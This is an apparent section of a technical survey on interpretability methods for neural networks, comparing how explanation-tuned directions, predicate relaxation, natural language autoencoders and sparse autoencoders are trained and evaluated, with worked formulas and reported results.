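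Short explanations are a problem when their wording is vague. Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague, and they quote a suggestion by Huang and colleagues that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English. A weighted sum is partly formal, since it specifies exactly how the concepts combine. But a person or a model still has to decide whether each concept is present, and two simulators can disagree about that even when they use the same weights.

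## What else can stand in for an explanation during gradient descent?

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, but an explanation is a string of words. A phrase like "musical instruments" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so there is no gradient for improving the wording. Gao's algorithm uses simulated activations in place of the explanation, and researchers have used several other substitutes.

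| Stand-in for the explanation | What gradient descent changes | What stays fixed | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated activations (Gao's algorithm) | A direction | The simulated activations | A language model describes the direction's top texts |
| A vector compared with text embeddings | That vector | The embeddings | A language model proposes phrases, and a correlation ranks them |
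| A blend of possible words | The model that writes explanations | The simulator, within each step | The model's own output |
| Texts written about a concept | A direction | The texts and their labels | Someone chooses the concept first |
| A direction's effect on the vocabulary | A rotation of one neuron's weights | The network | A language model describes the most affected tokens |
| A model that turns text into activations | That model | The sampled descriptions, within each step | A second model writes them and learns by trial and error |

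### A vector in place of a yes-or-no question

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes large collections of text using predicates, which are phrases such as "discusses the U.S. Election" that are either true or false of a text. A language model reads a text x and a predicate φ and answers yes or no, which sets φ(x) to 1 or 0.

These numbers feed into a statistical model. With predicates φ₁, …, φ_K and weights w₁, …, w_K, the model gives each text in the collection a probability proportional to

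exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)).

Suppose "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. A Spanish football report then gets exp(3) and an English recipe gets exp(−5), so the report is about 3,000 times as likely under the model. The same formula can describe clusters, with one predicate for each, or trends, with weights that change over time. A third version uses the yes-or-no answers to predict which class a text belongs to.

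Fitting the model means finding the predicates and weights that make the observed data most likely. The weights are easy to adjust, but the predicates are words, which gradient descent can't adjust directly. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace φ(x) with a dot product, v·e(x), where e(x) is the text's embedding, computed by a separate neural network. Both v and e(x) are vectors of length one. The researchers call v a continuous relaxation of the predicate. If the best predicate were "is sports-related", v should point towards the embeddings of texts about sport.

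The dot product changes smoothly with v, so the likelihood now has a gradient. For a single predicate with weight w, the log-probability of a text x is

w v·e(x) − log Σ exp(w v·e(x′)),

where the sum runs over every text x′ in the collection. Its gradient with respect to v is

w [e(x) − Σ p(x′)e(x′)].

The second term is the average embedding under the model's current probabilities. When the weight is positive, each step moves v towards the texts it should pick out and away from those to which the model already assigns high probability. The embeddings and weights stay fixed during this step.

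To turn v back into words, the researchers sort a sample of texts by v·e(x) and ask GPT-3.5 what the texts near the end of the list have in common. GPT-3.5 proposes several predicates. A smaller language model, Flan-T5, judges whether each predicate is true of each sampled text, and the algorithm keeps the five predicates whose judgments correlate best with the dot products.

Suppose v has dot products of 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.6 with a football report, a tennis report, a recipe and an opera review. The answers to "is about sport" are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which correlate with the dot products at 0.94. The answers to "is about football" are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which correlate at only 0.63. The broader predicate therefore ranks higher.

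The algorithm starts with the embeddings of randomly chosen texts as its vectors. It alternates between optimising the vectors and the weights, then converts every vector to a predicate. In each of ten further rounds, it finds the predicate that contributes least, optimises a new vector to replace it, and uses that vector to get five candidate predicates. It chooses among these by how well Flan-T5's answers to each one fit the data, so the vector only helps to propose candidates.

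The researchers tested the clustering version on 2,048 texts from each of five collections with known topics. They matched each learned predicate to a topic and used the F1 score to measure how well it picked out that topic's texts.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.64 |
| No relaxation (five random proposals in place of the five best-correlated) | 0.56 |
| No refinement (stops after the first conversion to words) | 0.53 |
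| Asking a language model for predicates directly | 0.27 |
| Full method with uninformative embeddings | 0.50 |
| K-means on the embeddings, with no descriptions | 0.65 |

Relaxation and refinement both help, and the full method also beat both reduced versions on the time-series and classification tests. But the benefit of relaxation varies by dataset. It raised the score from 0.31 to 0.45 on a collection of legislative bills with 21 topics, while random proposals did just as well, at 0.86, on a collection of news stories with four topics.

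The uninformative embeddings gave every text its own axis, so they contained no information about which texts are alike. With these embeddings, the full method scored 0.50, lower than it did without any relaxation. Gradient descent on a poor stand-in can therefore give worse results than choosing at random. With good embeddings, the method nearly matched K-means, so requiring each cluster to have a description barely reduced accuracy.

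The wording of the predicates improved less than their F1 score. GPT-4 rated how close the learned predicates were in meaning to the true topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.57 for the full method and 0.54 for each of the two reduced versions. In one collection, "animal" and "plant" had the same closest match, "a specific species of plant or animal". The closest match to "artist" was "music", with an F1 of only 0.37.

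Like Gao's algorithm, this one alternates between adjusting a vector and describing it. The vector v can also be a direction in a neural network's activation space, since a text embedding can be the network's last-layer activations. But Zhong and colleagues use the embedding network only to take measurements, and discard v once they have a predicate. Their method explains datasets, and its results do not show whether the embedding network, or any other network, represents the topics it finds. They mention that the classification version could explain what activates a neuron, but they did not test this.

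To use the method for that purpose, a researcher could replace e(x) with a layer's activations and the data's likelihood with a neuron's recorded activity. The main obstacle would be the number of yes-or-no answers needed. Testing five candidates on 2,048 texts takes 10,240 answers, and ten rounds take more than 100,000. Zhong and colleagues list this as a limitation and also note that predicates sometimes duplicate one another.

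A text embedding can also produce a direction inside the network under study. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) does this for image classifiers using CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space. A learned map h converts the classifier's features z into CLIP's space. The direction for a caption is the gradient, with respect to z, of the similarity between h(z) and the caption's embedding. For a photograph of a brambling, an orange-breasted finch, the direction for "orange plumage" is the change in z that most rapidly increases the similarity between h(z) and the embedding of that phrase.

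If h(z) = Wz + b and the similarity is a dot product, this direction is Wᵀt for every image. With cosine similarity, it also depends on the image. The method measures how fast the classifier's score for a class changes along each caption's direction and reports the most influential captions. The words come from a list of candidates, so nobody has to describe a direction afterwards. However, errors in the map h cause errors in the direction.

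### Passing a gradient through the words

An earlier approach kept explanations in words and approximated the missing gradient. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to answer questions and explain each answer. A second language model, the simulator, predicted the first model's answer from the question and the explanation. This resembles OpenAI's later scoring method, except that the explanations were of single answers rather than units inside a network.

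An explanation can make the simulator's job trivial by restating the answer. The researchers therefore trained the first model to minimise

−[α log p(y | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(y | e)],

where x is the question, y the first model's answer, e its explanation, and p the simulator's probability. The first term rewards explanations that help the simulator. The second penalises explanations from which the simulator can guess the answer without seeing the question. The number α sets the balance between them.

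The model writes its explanation by choosing the most probable word at each position. A small change in its weights usually leaves every choice the same, so the gradient is zero. The Gumbel-softmax trick avoids this by adding random noise to the choice and computing the gradient through the words' probabilities. Hase and colleagues used the trick without the noise. The simulator reads the words the model chose, but the gradient calculation treats each one as a blend of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities.

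Suppose the candidates for one position are "loud", "brass" and "red", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The simulator reads "loud". Its gradient suggests that, relative to "loud", the loss would fall by 1 with "brass" and rise by 0.5 with "red". The weighted average of these estimated changes is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.2. The gradient for each word's logit, the number that determines its probability, is the probability times the difference between the word's estimate and this average:

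- "loud": 0.5 × (0 + 0.2) = 0.10
- "brass": 0.3 × (−1 + 0.2) = −0.24
- "red": 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.14

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it makes "brass" more likely and the other two less likely. But the simulator never received "brass" as input. The estimate extends the slope of the loss at "loud" in a straight line to "brass", and the true change in loss could be quite different.

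The gains were small. The researchers scored explanations by how many percentage points they added to the simulator's accuracy, giving equal weight to explanations that revealed the answer and those that did not. They trained two kinds of model on two datasets, and only one of the four changes in score was statistically significant. That score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so the explanations still lowered the simulator's accuracy on average. On one dataset, the share of explanations that revealed the answer fell from 86 to 75 percent.

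Hase and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient through the words. The simulator's success is the reward, and training makes an explanation more likely in proportion to its reward. Their training was unstable, but later work on much larger models has used the same idea.

### Texts written about a concept

Simulated activations turn an explanation into labels for existing texts. A language model can also write new texts to fit the explanation. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concept descriptions from Neuronpedia and had GPT-4o-mini write 72 passages containing each concept. For contrast, they used 72 ordinary responses by Gemma 2, the model under study. They ran Gemma on all the passages and recorded its residual stream activations. Training then used only the activations and labels, not the wording of the concept. Each passage costs less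 than $0.00006, so the texts for one concept cost less than a cent.

The simplest way to get a direction from these data is to subtract the average activation on the contrasting passages from the average on the concept's passages. This difference in means requires no gradient descent, but it is related to the direction step in Gao's algorithm. If a share q of the tokens comes from the concept's passages, the covariance between the activations and the labels is q(1 − q) times the difference in means. The difference in means is therefore proportional to the vector c, without the factor Σ⁻¹ that cancels unwanted features.

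A linear probe uses gradient descent to learn a direction w so that σ(w·h), where σ is the logistic function, predicts whether an activation h comes from one of the concept's passages. If y is the label, 1 or 0, the gradient of the probe's loss is the average of (σ(w·h) − y)h. Each step adds to w the activations whose predictions are too low and subtracts those whose predictions are too high.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect the concept and, when added to Gemma's activations, to make Gemma more likely to output the concept's passages. The gradient therefore passes through Gemma, whose weights stay fixed.

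To test detection, the researchers used new passages, including some that contain a related word in an unrelated sense. They tested steering by adding the direction to Gemma's activations while it responded to an instruction. A language model rated the responses for relevance, fluency and the presence of the concept. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma.

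| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best separates the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | n/a |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods detect the concepts about equally well, but they differ greatly in how well they steer. A probe only needs to find a pattern that separates the two sets of passages, and that pattern may have little effect on what Gemma writes. ReFT-r1 steers better because its training directly rewards that effect, though asking for the concept in a prompt works better still.

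The detection scores are less impressive than they look, since counting words gets 0.914 without using Gemma's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the concept's training passages and Gemma wrote the others, so a direction could score higher by distinguishing the two models' writing. The passages also contain each concept far more often than ordinary text does. When the researchers added enough negative examples to bring the concept's share down to about 1 percent, the F1 score of the difference in means fell from 0.92 to 0.71 in one layer of the smaller Gemma.

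The autoencoder features scored low partly because their descriptions were poor. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and chose the feature that best separated the training passages, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The supervised methods avoid this problem because they start from the description, but they can find only concepts that someone has listed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses text-derived directions to put an activation into words. It derives a direction from each candidate phrase alone, then ranks the phrases by comparing their directions with the activation.

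### Directions that affect few words

ROTATE, a method from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), uses no explanation or example texts while it searches. It starts from the weights that connect one neuron to the residual stream. Multiplying such a weight vector w by the matrix that a language model uses to choose its next token gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers show which tokens the vector is most closely aligned with, which for output weights are the tokens the neuron promotes.

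The stand-in for a good explanation is the kurtosis of the values a direction gives to the tokens in the vocabulary. If token i has the value zᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these values, the kurtosis is the average of ((zᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few values are far from the rest. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a vector that raises 50 related tokens equally and leaves the others at zero has a kurtosis of about 2,000. If it also raises 50 unrelated tokens by the same amount, the kurtosis drops to about 1,000. Maximising kurtosis therefore tends to separate the two groups.

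The researchers checked this idea on neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in one language model and 95 percent in another.

Kurtosis alone would favour ever shorter lists, since a vector that raises a single token has a kurtosis of about 100,000. ROTATE therefore also keeps the new vector v close to the neuron's original weights, by minimising

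−λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance. It finds v by applying a reflection, R = I − 2hhᵀ/|h|², and adjusting h by gradient descent. A reflection preserves length, and choosing h = w − v turns w into any other vector v of the same length, so this amounts to a search over all directions.

Repeated runs on the same neuron find the same v, much as repeated direction steps do in Gao's algorithm, so after each run ROTATE excludes from the calculation the tokens with the most extreme values and searches again, 50 times in all. It also leaves out "glitch tokens", which were rare in the language model's training data and whose unusual embeddings would otherwise pull the search toward them. A language model describes each direction in words only after the search, using the direction's 50 top tokens and the texts that activate it most.

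Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched it and 40 that did not. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more for 46 to 71 percent of ROTATE's descriptions, depending on the layer, compared with 33 to 49 percent for sparse autoencoder features aligned with the same neuron. The researchers also gave a judge a text that activated the neuron and five descriptions, one from that neuron and four from others. The judge picked the right description 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

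They then removed one direction at a time from a neuron's input weights. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on the texts that best matched the direction and hardly changed on its other texts. Part of the fall is a mathematical consequence of grouping the texts by how strongly they aligned with the removed direction. The lack of change on the other texts is better evidence that the directions are separate. On the output side, removing a direction cut the frequency of its tokens by 87 to 90 percent in text that the language model generated from the neuron's weights. Removing a different direction raised the frequency of those tokens by 14 to 24 percent on average, with large variation between cases.

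Combining the descriptions of a neuron's directions also gave a better description of the neuron. On moderately activating texts, ranked 100 to 500, a judge preferred these descriptions to Transluce's in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. On the texts with the highest activations, they did about as well as descriptions from a simpler method that combines top texts with top tokens.

ROTATE splits one neuron into many directions, whereas Gao's algorithm combines many neurons into one. ROTATE's directions lie in the residual stream, not in the MLP's activation space. The method also depends on concepts having their own words in the vocabulary. A direction for passages in a formal style might have a simple explanation but no short list of tokens, so kurtosis could miss it.

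### A model that turns text into activations

The most direct stand-in is a neural network that takes an explanation as input and outputs a vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and is trained to output h. It consists of the first layers of the model under study, up to the layer that h came from, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

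Both models learn from the squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The researchers first scale activations to length one. If the reconstruction also has length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes the reward in this form.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary gradient descent, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer cannot learn this way because its output is text. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Within each step, the reconstructor is a fixed scorer, like Gao's simulator, but it predicts the whole layer's activation at one token instead of one unit's activation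 at every token.

Reconstruction error can fall even when the text is unreadable, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be representing at the end of a passage. After this, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised the share to 60 to 80 percent. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the further training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

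The trained reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed both versions, and took the difference between the vectors. Adding this difference to Claude's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, Claude's instructions hinted at a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude more likely to give an odd number.

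A direction made this way needs no search or simulated activations, but its quality depends on what the reconstructor has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a false description can still give a good reconstruction, because the share of variance explained only measures how well the vectors match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often made false claims about the text, at roughly the same rate throughout training. On average, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true. They found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly.

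*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a more severe test. It compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one that started from deliberately false summaries. The first accounted for 70 percent of the variance and the second for 68 percent, yet a judge rated 99.3 percent of the second one's claims as implausible. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent as reconstruction improved.

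A likely reason is that the false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached 67 percent. The reconstructor may therefore get most of its information from a few correct words and make no use of the rest. This experiment used a small model and little training data. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate, with 64 percent of claims about a text's theme judged plausible.

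Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar gap with Qwen3-8B. During the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became more informative on every test. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem. Training may replace information that contributes little to reconstruction with details that contribute more, such as quotations from the text.

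The researchers tried adding a reward for claims that a language model judged to be true. The descriptions became vague and full of hedges when this reward was used throughout training. Using it only for 50 extra rounds at the end made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, though the autoencoder became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

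## Do sparse autoencoders find explainable directions without being told to?

Gao's algorithm uses explanations to choose its directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a layer's activations alone. Researchers ask a language model to explain these directions only after training. If the directions score better than neurons, it cannot be because they were chosen to suit the explainer.

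### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activation vector a(x) into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild a(x) from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model, the encoder computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢᵀ(a(x) − b) + eᵢ)

for each unit i from 1 to m. Training sets the weights wᵢ, the offset eᵢ and the constant vector b. The decoder then forms the weighted sum

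â(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ,

where d₁, …, dₘ are the decoder directions. This is the sum that the superposition hypothesis assumes, and m is usually larger than the number of neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues mostly studied an SAE with 4,096 directions.

Training minimises the average, over a large sample of tokens, of

|a(x) − â(x)|² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x)).

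The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few directions at each token. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The decoder directions dᵢ must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every dᵢ and halving every fᵢ.

The earlier example of a two-neuron layer with three features 120 degrees apart shows why this loss can find feature directions. Suppose only one feature is present at a time, with strength 1. An SAE whose three directions match the features can rebuild each activation from a single direction, with a penalty of λ. An SAE with four directions, pointing both ways along each neuron axis, can also rebuild every activation exactly. But the second feature's activation, (−½, √3/2), takes 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37λ.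 The penalty is the same for the third feature and λ for the first, so the average is 1.24λ. The penalty therefore favours the feature directions, although nothing in the loss refers to what the features mean.

The penalty also makes the activations too small. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by penalising the number of active units instead of the sum of their activations. At any single token, that number changes in jumps as the threshold for a unit to become active moves, so it has no useful slope. Its average over many tokens changes smoothly with the threshold, and the researchers estimate the slope of that average from tokens where a unit's value is close to the threshold. TopK SAEs, which Leo Gao worked on at OpenAI, need no penalty because the encoder keeps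 the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Each unit has encoder weights wᵢ, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction. A tuned direction θ resembles the encoder weights, since both are used to compute a value from the layer and can have negative weights that cancel unwanted features. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, the median cosine similarity between a unit's two vectors was only 0.5. An explanation based on activating texts describes the encoder's behaviour, so it can be accurate even if the decoder direction is wrong.

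### Good reconstruction without the right features

The loss works in the two-neuron example because only one feature is present at a time. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same arrangement with all three features present, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder outputs 0.3 for the first feature and zero for the other two. They prove that an SAE recovers the true features when these are extremely sparse, but generally does not otherwise.

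Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features present at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of units and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which shares a fixed number of active units across a batch of tokens, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

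When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in text, TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. TopK's success can also depend on choosing k well, and nobody knows the right k for a real layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment with artificial data, in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when k rose from 20 to 50.

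### Early scores against neurons

These failures concern features that the experimenters had defined. The first results on a separate question, whether an SAE's units have short explanations, were encouraging.

Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE directions clearly beat random ones in the early layers of Pythia-70M. They also scored the residual stream's coordinate axes, PCA directions and ICA directions, using 150 directions of each kind and GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The SAE directions scored higher than all of these in the early layers, but by layer 4 they scored only about as well as the ICA directions. Scores on random fragments alone were lower for every method, but the SAE directions kept their lead, especially in the early layers.

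Scores varied widely between individual directions. Of the first five in layer 1, one that GPT-4 explained as the number 5, along with some names and nouns, scored 0.57. Another, explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

SAEs with fewer directions than the stream had dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so the advantage does not depend on having more directions than dimensions. This makes it weaker evidence for superposition. The method worked less well in MLP layers, where many units never became active. In one SAE with twice as many units as the layer had neurons, fewer than half were active enough to explain. Many of the remaining units still scored higher than the neurons.

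Bricken and colleagues had a human annotator rate examples from the whole range of each unit's activations, to avoid favouring units that are easy to explain only when they activate most strongly. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the SAE's units and zero for the neurons. The sample was small, with 162 units and neurons in total.

In the automated test, Claude wrote an explanation of each SAE unit and neuron, then used it to predict activations at 540 tokens in 60 short excerpts. Half of the excerpts again came from across the activation range, and the rest were random or showed strongly activating tokens in other contexts. Rank correlations between predicted and real activations were significantly higher for SAE units than for neurons. Claude also used each explanation to judge which tokens the unit or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for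 SAE units and 58 percent for neurons, where chance was 50 percent. For both, Claude had seen the ten most promoted tokens when writing the explanation, but the test used different ones.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly replace simulation with easier tests, so their scores cannot be compared with those correlations, or with one another.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 randomly chosen units from each SAE, then predicted which of 100 texts would activate each unit. Half of the texts activated the unit, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.50. The average accuracy for a BatchTopK SAE was 0.90.

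The researchers then trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It scored 0.88, almost as high as an ordinary SAE. Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers conclude that a high score does not show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

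That conclusion holds for the decoder, but this baseline is not fully random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of 0.02. The encoder, which determines which texts activate a unit, was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder weights at random values instead, only about 30 percent of the units scored above 0.7, so training the encoder does seem to matter for explanations.

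Other researchers have checked whether changes to the loss affect explanations:

- *C²R* (2026) adds a term that encourages consistency between samples, to stop one feature from splitting into several units. GPT-5-mini predicted whether each of 128 units would activate on 15 unseen texts, and the new term made no significant difference.
- *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between directions. Llama 3.1 8B matched an explanation to the right one of five texts 37 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and the strength of the penalty made no significant difference.
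- *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs for images. These made the images that activate each unit more alike without harming reconstruction.

The last of these shows that a loss can make units more coherent without using any language. The measure in that case also used no verbal explanations, and neither does the one in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), where a language model sees four texts that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. This test measures a unit's coherence separately from the explainer's ability to describe it.

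Most of these tests use randomly chosen texts as negative examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, count correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence for an explanation. For stronger evidence, they ask for negative examples close to the concept and proof that the explanation does not fit similar units equally well. The second requirement is hard to meet in an SAE with tens of thousands of units, because many of them respond to nearly the same thing.

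### One direction at a time, or a whole set

Each run of Gao's algorithm gives one direction, which later runs may find again. An SAE gives as many directions as the researcher asks for, but this is not the number of features in the layer. Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, in an SAE with 512 units, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. A given SAE unit may not have a short explanation, whereas tuning continues until it finds a direction that fits one or the researcher gives up.

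The reconstruction term requires the SAE's directions to jointly account for the layer's activity, a requirement Gao's algorithm lacks. Bricken and colleagues measured how well the directions do this by replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted text. Predictions worsened 21 percent as much as when the activations were set to zero, so they describe the SAE as recovering 79 percent of the MLP's contribution. An SAE with 131,072 units and a weaker penalty recovered 94.5 percent. They consider such figures overestimates, because a model with no MLP is an especially weak baseline.

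When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. The model had been roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens, and now it was choosing among 40, so the SAE had lost a good deal of information.

A unit can contribute to the 79 percent even if its explanation predicts nothing, so good coverage by the directions does not mean good coverage by their explanations. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for every layer of two Qwen3 models and evaluated them by reconstruction and by the model's performance afterwards, rather than by explanation scores. Replacing the real activations with simulated ones would test the explanations directly, but Bricken and colleagues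 estimated in 2023 that doing this for 100,000 units on a single 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000.

An SAE costs far less per direction than tuning does. Korznikov and colleagues trained 73,728 units in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, or 0.6 seconds per unit. EleutherAI estimates that explaining and scoring 1.5 million units costs $1,300, which is less than a tenth of a cent per unit. A tuning run with ten rounds of 1,000 newly simulated texts would cost about $150 at Neuronpedia's price for GPT-4, although smaller simulators would reduce this.

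But someone who wants only one concept would have to train a whole SAE, unless a suitable one is already public, and even then it might have no unit for that concept. Finding rare concepts takes a large SAE and a lot of text. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 times as many units as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion weights.

### What the explainer can already describe

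Tuning can only reward patterns that the explainer has put into words and the simulator can recognise. An SAE's loss doesn't have this restriction, and *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are best suited to finding concepts nobody has listed in advance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one SAE unit separated Italian places from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated explanation was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The explanation came after training, so the mistake did not affect the unit, and someone could correct it later. In Gao's algorithm, the next direction step would have fitted the direction to that wrong explanation.

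SAEs have their own biases towards features that are common in the training text and that occur with few other features. Researchers can also reintroduce the explainer's bias by keeping only the units whose explanations score well. For some experiments, *Activation Oracles* (2025) explained 20,000 units in each layer and kept the roughly 15,000 whose explanations did well in a detection test with GPT-5 mini. The discarded quarter may include meaningful units that GPT-5 mini could not describe.

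### Adding language to the loss

No SAE published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include an explanation score in its loss. In principle, one could. If sᵢ is the simulated activation for unit i's current explanation, a researcher could subtract

μ[corr(f₁, s₁) + corr(f₂, s₂) + … + corr(fₘ, sₘ)]

from the usual loss, with μ setting its importance. As in Gao's algorithm, the simulated activations would stay fixed between explanation steps, so the new term would have a gradient. This would combine the SAE's coverage with pressure towards units that have short explanations.

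Cost is an obstacle. Simulating 1,000 texts for each of 4,096 units would cost about $61,000 at the price above, and the researcher would have to repeat the simulation whenever training changed the units enough to make their explanations outdated. Existing work that uses feedback from activations, such as *SAEExplainer*, trains the explainer and leaves the SAE unchanged.

The closest published method is *AlignSAE* (2025), which ties six of an SAE's units to six relations that a question can be about. After 100 passes through the data with only the reconstruction loss, training continues for another 500 with several added terms. One of them is

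−log[exp(z_y) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆))],

where z₁, …, z₆ are the activations of the six units and y is the correct relation. If all six activations are equal, this term is ln 6, about 1.79. If the correct unit has activation 3 and the others 0, it is 0.22. The loss therefore teaches each of the six units to respond to its own relation.

If training succeeds, this gives a few units a known meaning, but that meaning comes from category labels, not from an explanation. Replacing the relations' names with numbers would not change the training. Someone also has to choose the relations and label the data, and the remaining units still need explanations after training.

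An SAE for a model that handles both images and text may learn one unit for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions. *SAVERA* (2026) adds loss terms that make the units active for an image match those active for its caption. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves that two penalties of this general kind improve the match but worsen reconstruction. If one of them is too strong, the units for both the image and the text version of a feature stop activating.

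Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) tested the penalty on artificial data with known features. When images and text shared features in the way the penalty assumes, it raised how accurately the SAE's activations matched the true ones from 0.29 to 0.52. When they did not, accuracy was about the same with the penalty (0.81) as without it (0.83). In all this work, the captions describe images, and none of the penalties tests whether a sentence describes what a unit responds to.

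Natural language autoencoders do include explanations in the training loop, but they describe each activation separately and don't produce a fixed set of directions to compare with neurons.

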